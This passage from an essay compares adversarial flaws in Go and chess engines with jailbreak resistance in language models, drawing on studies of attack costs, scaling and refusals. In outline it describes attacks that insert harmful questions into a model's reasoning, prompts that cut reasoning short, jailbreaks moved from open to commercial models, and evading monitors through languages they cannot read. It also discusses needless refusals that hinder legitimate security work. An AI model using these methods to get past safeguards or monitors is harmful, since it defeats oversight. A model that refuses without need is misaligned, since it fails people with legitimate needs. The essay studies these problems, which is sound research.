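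David Wu, KataGo's creator, says in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024) that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Language models show a similar gap. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares models' scores on difficult science questions with their resistance to attacks in a public competition. The science scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

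In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute's testing team, acknowledges a slight upward trend. But the team took about 40 times as long to break one model as it did to break another released six months earlier, and Davies credits such gains to companies' work on safeguards.

The correlation has a weakness because companies differ in both how much they spend on safeguards and how capable their models are. Comparing models from one family reduces this problem. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and found that attacks on larger models took more computing power, but resistance to jailbreaks did not increase by as much.

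*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) describes an attack that inserts a harmful question and a short jailbreak into a model's reasoning. The smallest model in each family resisted it most often. Most users cannot edit a model's reasoning, so the attack matters mainly for open models.

### When more computation helps

Deeper search removed most of chess engines' horizon errors but did much less to correct KataGo's misjudgment of rings. In the OpenAI experiments, longer reasoning similarly brought large gains where the rules were clear but little or none where they were vague.

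Zaremba and colleagues also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. Attacks succeeded at every level, but they took 11 attempts per success at the lowest, about 16 at the middle three and 23 at the highest. When the researchers tried successful prompts from one level on the others, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

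*The Cost of Thinking* (2025), by contrast, compared models from Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao with their reasoning mode on and off, and found that jailbreaks almost always succeeded more often with it on. Both results can be right, since switching reasoning on may create a weakness that longer reasoning then reduces. Yong and Bach had already found that reasoning training can weaken refusals. Wu and Xiang add that some attacks on reasoning still work when the attacker cannot see the reasoning. A milder example from chess is that Leela won fewer games at queen odds when it searched beyond a certain point.

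An attacker can also reduce how much a model reasons before it answers. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that did this, and o1-mini was considerably more vulnerable to it than o1-preview. A person playing chess against an engine cannot shorten its search. However, developers of language models can watch for suspiciously short reasoning.

The prediction fits only partly, because a vague rule is a different fault from a wrong one. KataGo's ring of stones was either safe or not, and enough search could in principle determine which. When a rule is vague, more reasoning can't find the correct answer because there isn't one.

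### Training on the right situations

Training on neglected situations has often produced large gains from little data. It helped AlphaZero with fortresses, Leela with odds games, and language models with refusals and with tasks that users explained piece by piece.

The gains do not always carry over to similar cases. AlphaZero, for example, had trouble with new kinds of fortress. The prediction is therefore more reliable for ordinary users, whose conversations follow common patterns, than for attackers looking for cases the training missed.

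Nobody has shown that such training helps more than outside filters or longer reasoning. That would take an experiment comparing all three with equal resources. The success of Anthropic's classifiers does not settle the question, because they are outside filters that were also trained on imitations of the attacks they would face.

### Rising costs for attackers

The clearest evidence that jailbreaking models is taking more effort comes from the two models that Davies compared. The UK AI Security Institute broke the first in ten minutes with a jailbreak that was already public. Breaking the second took over seven hours of expert work and a new jailbreak. The institute still found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

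Chess engines became harder to beat until no human could do it, although some of their flaws remained. Language models could likewise become too hard to jailbreak, even if some flaws remain. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) offers a proof that for any safety policy, some prompt will evade it, but the proof gives no way to find that prompt. If finding it takes more resources than an attacker has, its existence makes little practical difference.

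Defenders may also have to increase their spending faster than attackers. In the experiments of *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attacks succeeded more often when both sides doubled their computing. If D is the computing spent on training the defence and A is what the attacker needs to keep the same success rate, the relationship is roughly

A = k × Dˢ, with s below 1

where k is a constant. If s were 0.5, a defender who spent 100 times as much would force the attacker to spend only ten times as much. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. The formula also describes only how fast costs grow, so the defender can still have the cheaper task, as in the nine rounds of Go training.

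### A language model that learned chess from lists of moves

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained small models with the same design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on chess games written as lists of moves. The basic version learned to predict the next part of a move, much as a language model predicts the next word, without being given the rules. Three other versions also learned from the full set of legal moves, the position on the board, or both. They trained each of the four versions on six sets of games, which produced 24 models.

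An attacker then played White against each model and made only legal moves. It won if the model replied with an illegal move or wrongly declared the game over. The strongest attacker looked one ply ahead. It chose the legal move a with the highest value of

max over illegal replies r of M(r | the game so far, then a)

where M is the probability that the model gives to a reply. Like the Go adversary, the attacker used the model's outputs to choose its moves.

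The table shows how often the basic models failed when they sampled from their four likeliest options.

| Training games | Random attacker won | Strongest attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random games | 96% | 99.8% |
| 2 million random games | 89% | 99.5% |
| 10 million random games | 70% | 96% |
| 500,000 high-quality games | 95% | 99.8% |
| 8 million games with Stockfish as White | 33% | 79% |
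| 16 million human games from Lichess | 25% | 65% |

More data helped, but no version of the training produced a model that always followed the rules. This would have been easy to miss in ordinary tests, because the basic model trained on Lichess games chose a legal move 99.85% of the time in unseen human games. If its errors were independent, it would make an illegal move as Black in only about 5% of average-length games.

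This model did much worse after unfamiliar openings. When it always played its most likely move and the game began with an opening from its training data, the strongest attacker won about 39% of the time. After random legal openings of 10, 20 and 30 moves by each side, the figure rose to 67%, 79% and 86%. Balogh and Jelasity think that training on sensible games keeps the model close to familiar positions, so it appears to have learned the rules better than it has.

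Many of the models also suddenly became unreliable after 150 plies, the maximum length of games in the training data. If they had tracked only the position on the board, the length of the game should not have mattered.

The models' internal activity often contained the right position anyway. The researchers trained a simple formula to reconstruct the board from that activity, then used an attack designed to make the reconstruction wrong. For models trained on the three largest datasets, only 2 to 19% of the illegal moves this attack produced would have been legal on the reconstructed board, so errors in the board explain few of the illegal moves. Yong and Bach's reasoning models similarly identified requests as harmful but answered them.

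Against the basic model trained on ten million random games, the strongest attacker won 97% of the time when the model always played its likeliest move, but more than half of those wins came from the model ending the game too early, not from illegal moves. The models had only 86 million parameters and no safety training. The experiment is strong evidence that a model can get good average results without fully learning the rules, but it does not test whether a model will refuse a harmful request.

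### Gleave's forecast

After the Go defences failed, Adam Gleave told Scientific American in July 2024 that if researchers could not solve the problem in a domain as simple as Go, he saw "little prospect of patching similar issues like jailbreaks in ChatGPT" in the near term.

Tseng and colleagues had good reasons to expect Go to be easier to defend. Go programs were already far stronger than people, and the rules limited an attacker to a small set of moves. Because Go has a clear winner, resisting attacks need not conflict with playing well. The researchers also had a specific weakness to fix, which a person could explain to a novice.

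Gleave was right that jailbreaks would not soon disappear. The UK institute was still breaking every model it tested in late 2025, and Wu still calls KataGo's ring problem unsolved. But Gleave was too pessimistic about how well developers could protect their models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which his own organisation published two years after the forecast, reports no universal jailbreak for two of the four models tested, though his forecast still looked accurate for the other two.

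Effort may be part of the explanation. Wu spent several hours choosing the first ring positions for KataGo's training, while FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady investment. But effort cannot be the whole explanation, because the nine-round defence took much more work than Wu's and still failed.

Another difference is that a language model can decline to answer, whereas a game engine has to move on its turn even when every move it can evaluate well is bad. Levy used this requirement to win by waiting. A separate program can also stop a language model's reply halfway. Developers can therefore block a dangerous request without training the main model to handle it well.

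### Disputed harm and needless refusals

A chess game has a result that both players accept, but people often disagree about whether an answer is harmful. In Zaremba and colleagues' test with instructions planted in web pages, human judges and the automatic grader always agreed on whether the attack had worked. For misuse requests, even human judges often disagreed. In one case, an attacking program turned a plainly harmful request into a general question about online privacy. A good answer to that question could have served the original purpose without breaking any rule.

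This makes jailbreak success rates less exact than win rates in Go. Developers can reduce the problem by focusing on subjects where almost everyone agrees about the harm and few people have a legitimate need to ask. Biological weapons are the main example. Davies reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful requests.

Refusing too much also does harm. In *The safety penalty*, a post for the security company Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that increasingly restrictive models slow down teams responding to cyberattacks, while the attackers face no such limits. Cisco has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells security products, but the problem is real, since defenders and attackers may both need to know how the same malicious code works.

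Game programs face a milder version of this trade-off, because it affects a program's results, whereas a needless refusal by a language model affects a person with a legitimate question. The hardened KataGo played worse in normal games, and a fix for fortresses can fail Stockfish's testing. The low refusal rate of Anthropic's latest classifiers suggests that needless refusals can be rare if a filter covers only a few subjects.

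### One success and many attempts

A match counts every game, but someone who wants a single forbidden fact needs to succeed only once, like ArnieChipmunk against LeelaKnightOdds.

Repeated attempts matter when an attacker needs many answers, as in building a weapon. Suppose the attacker needs ten answers and has a jailbreak that works 75% of the time, independently on each try. With one try per question, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. With three tries per question, the chance of getting a given answer rises to 98%, and the chance of getting all ten rises to 85%.

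The answers also have to be correct, and developers cannot rely on a jailbreak to make them wrong. Some jailbreaks make a model less accurate, as two did with Claude, but the UK institute found that its universal jailbreaks produced answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) makes the same claim in its title.

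A company can limit an attacker's attempts by monitoring use, banning accounts and changing its filters during an attack, which the Go experiments did not allow. If finding a jailbreak takes 2,000 suspicious prompts and the company bans an account after 20, the attacker needs 100 accounts.

This protection weakens if the attacker can practise elsewhere. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (2026), a podcast episode, describes jailbreaks that researchers found on small open models and then used successfully on leading commercial ones. Nobody can ban attackers from a model running on their own computers. Filters can also have gaps. The UK institute points out that a capable model may be able to interpret a language or code that a weaker monitoring program cannot, so an attacker can use that language or code to avoid the monitor.

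### Shared methods and automated attackers

Blitz players learned from one another how to close the position against Rybka, but each still had to play the game well. Copying a jailbreak takes no skill, as Struppek and colleagues showed with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. FAR.AI's testers built some of their successful attacks on other models from material in public forums and code repositories that they say anyone could find in about 15 minutes.

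Publishing a jailbreak also helps defenders, because they can then train models against it, and some companies pay people to report new ones. But Davies warns against expecting defenders to stop all jailbreaks soon. In two years of testing, his team has responded to each improvement in safeguards with more sophisticated attacks.

Attackers of language models can also use AI. The CyberScoop episode covers attacking programs that researchers train by reinforcement learning, as the Go researchers trained their adversary. Human chess players never had such a program to search for an engine's weaknesses and relied on study, intuition and experiments in their own games.

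The chess record probably understates how many exploitable flaws the engines had, because human losses showed only that people could no longer find and reach those flaws. KataGo also looked unbeatable for humans until a program discovered the ring, which Pelrine could then use without a computer's help. Chess is the better guide to ordinary users, who come across a model's weak points by chance, and Go to determined attackers.

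Defenders can run the same kind of search before they release a model. In Go this was not enough, mainly because each new attack took so much computation to find. Language models may be easier to test this way, since each failed attempt takes one prompt instead of a whole game.

### Blind spots that hardly cost a game

A chess engine can misjudge a fortress that a beginner would understand and still beat every human, because its opponents almost never reach one. Some people who fear an AI takeover argue that an AI system could likewise keep absurd weaknesses and still defeat humanity. On this view, neither rings in Go nor jailbreaks show that advanced AI would be easy to beat.

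The argument works well for average results. Someone who prepares for a tournament with Stockfish loses very little because of its trouble with fortresses. If p(x) is how often situation x comes up and L(x) is the loss when it does, what matters to the player is

the sum over all x of p(x) × L(x)

and a rare mistake adds almost nothing to it. An attacker chooses x, so a safety team also has to consider the largest L(x) that an attacker can reach.

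Suppose a model fails in one kind of conversation, which ordinary users start once in every million conversations. At ten million conversations a day, the model would fail about ten times a day. An attacker who knows how to start that conversation can cause the failure every time and teach others to do the same. The harm can also be harder to make up for than in chess. The worst blunder loses one game, and the engine can win the next, but no number of helpful answers makes up for one that helps someone kill thousands of people.

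*Ironing Out the Squiggles* argues that such failures also matter where nobody expects an attacker, because they reveal that a system has learned something different from what its developers intended. KataGo's results against ordinary opponents gave no sign that it misjudged rings.
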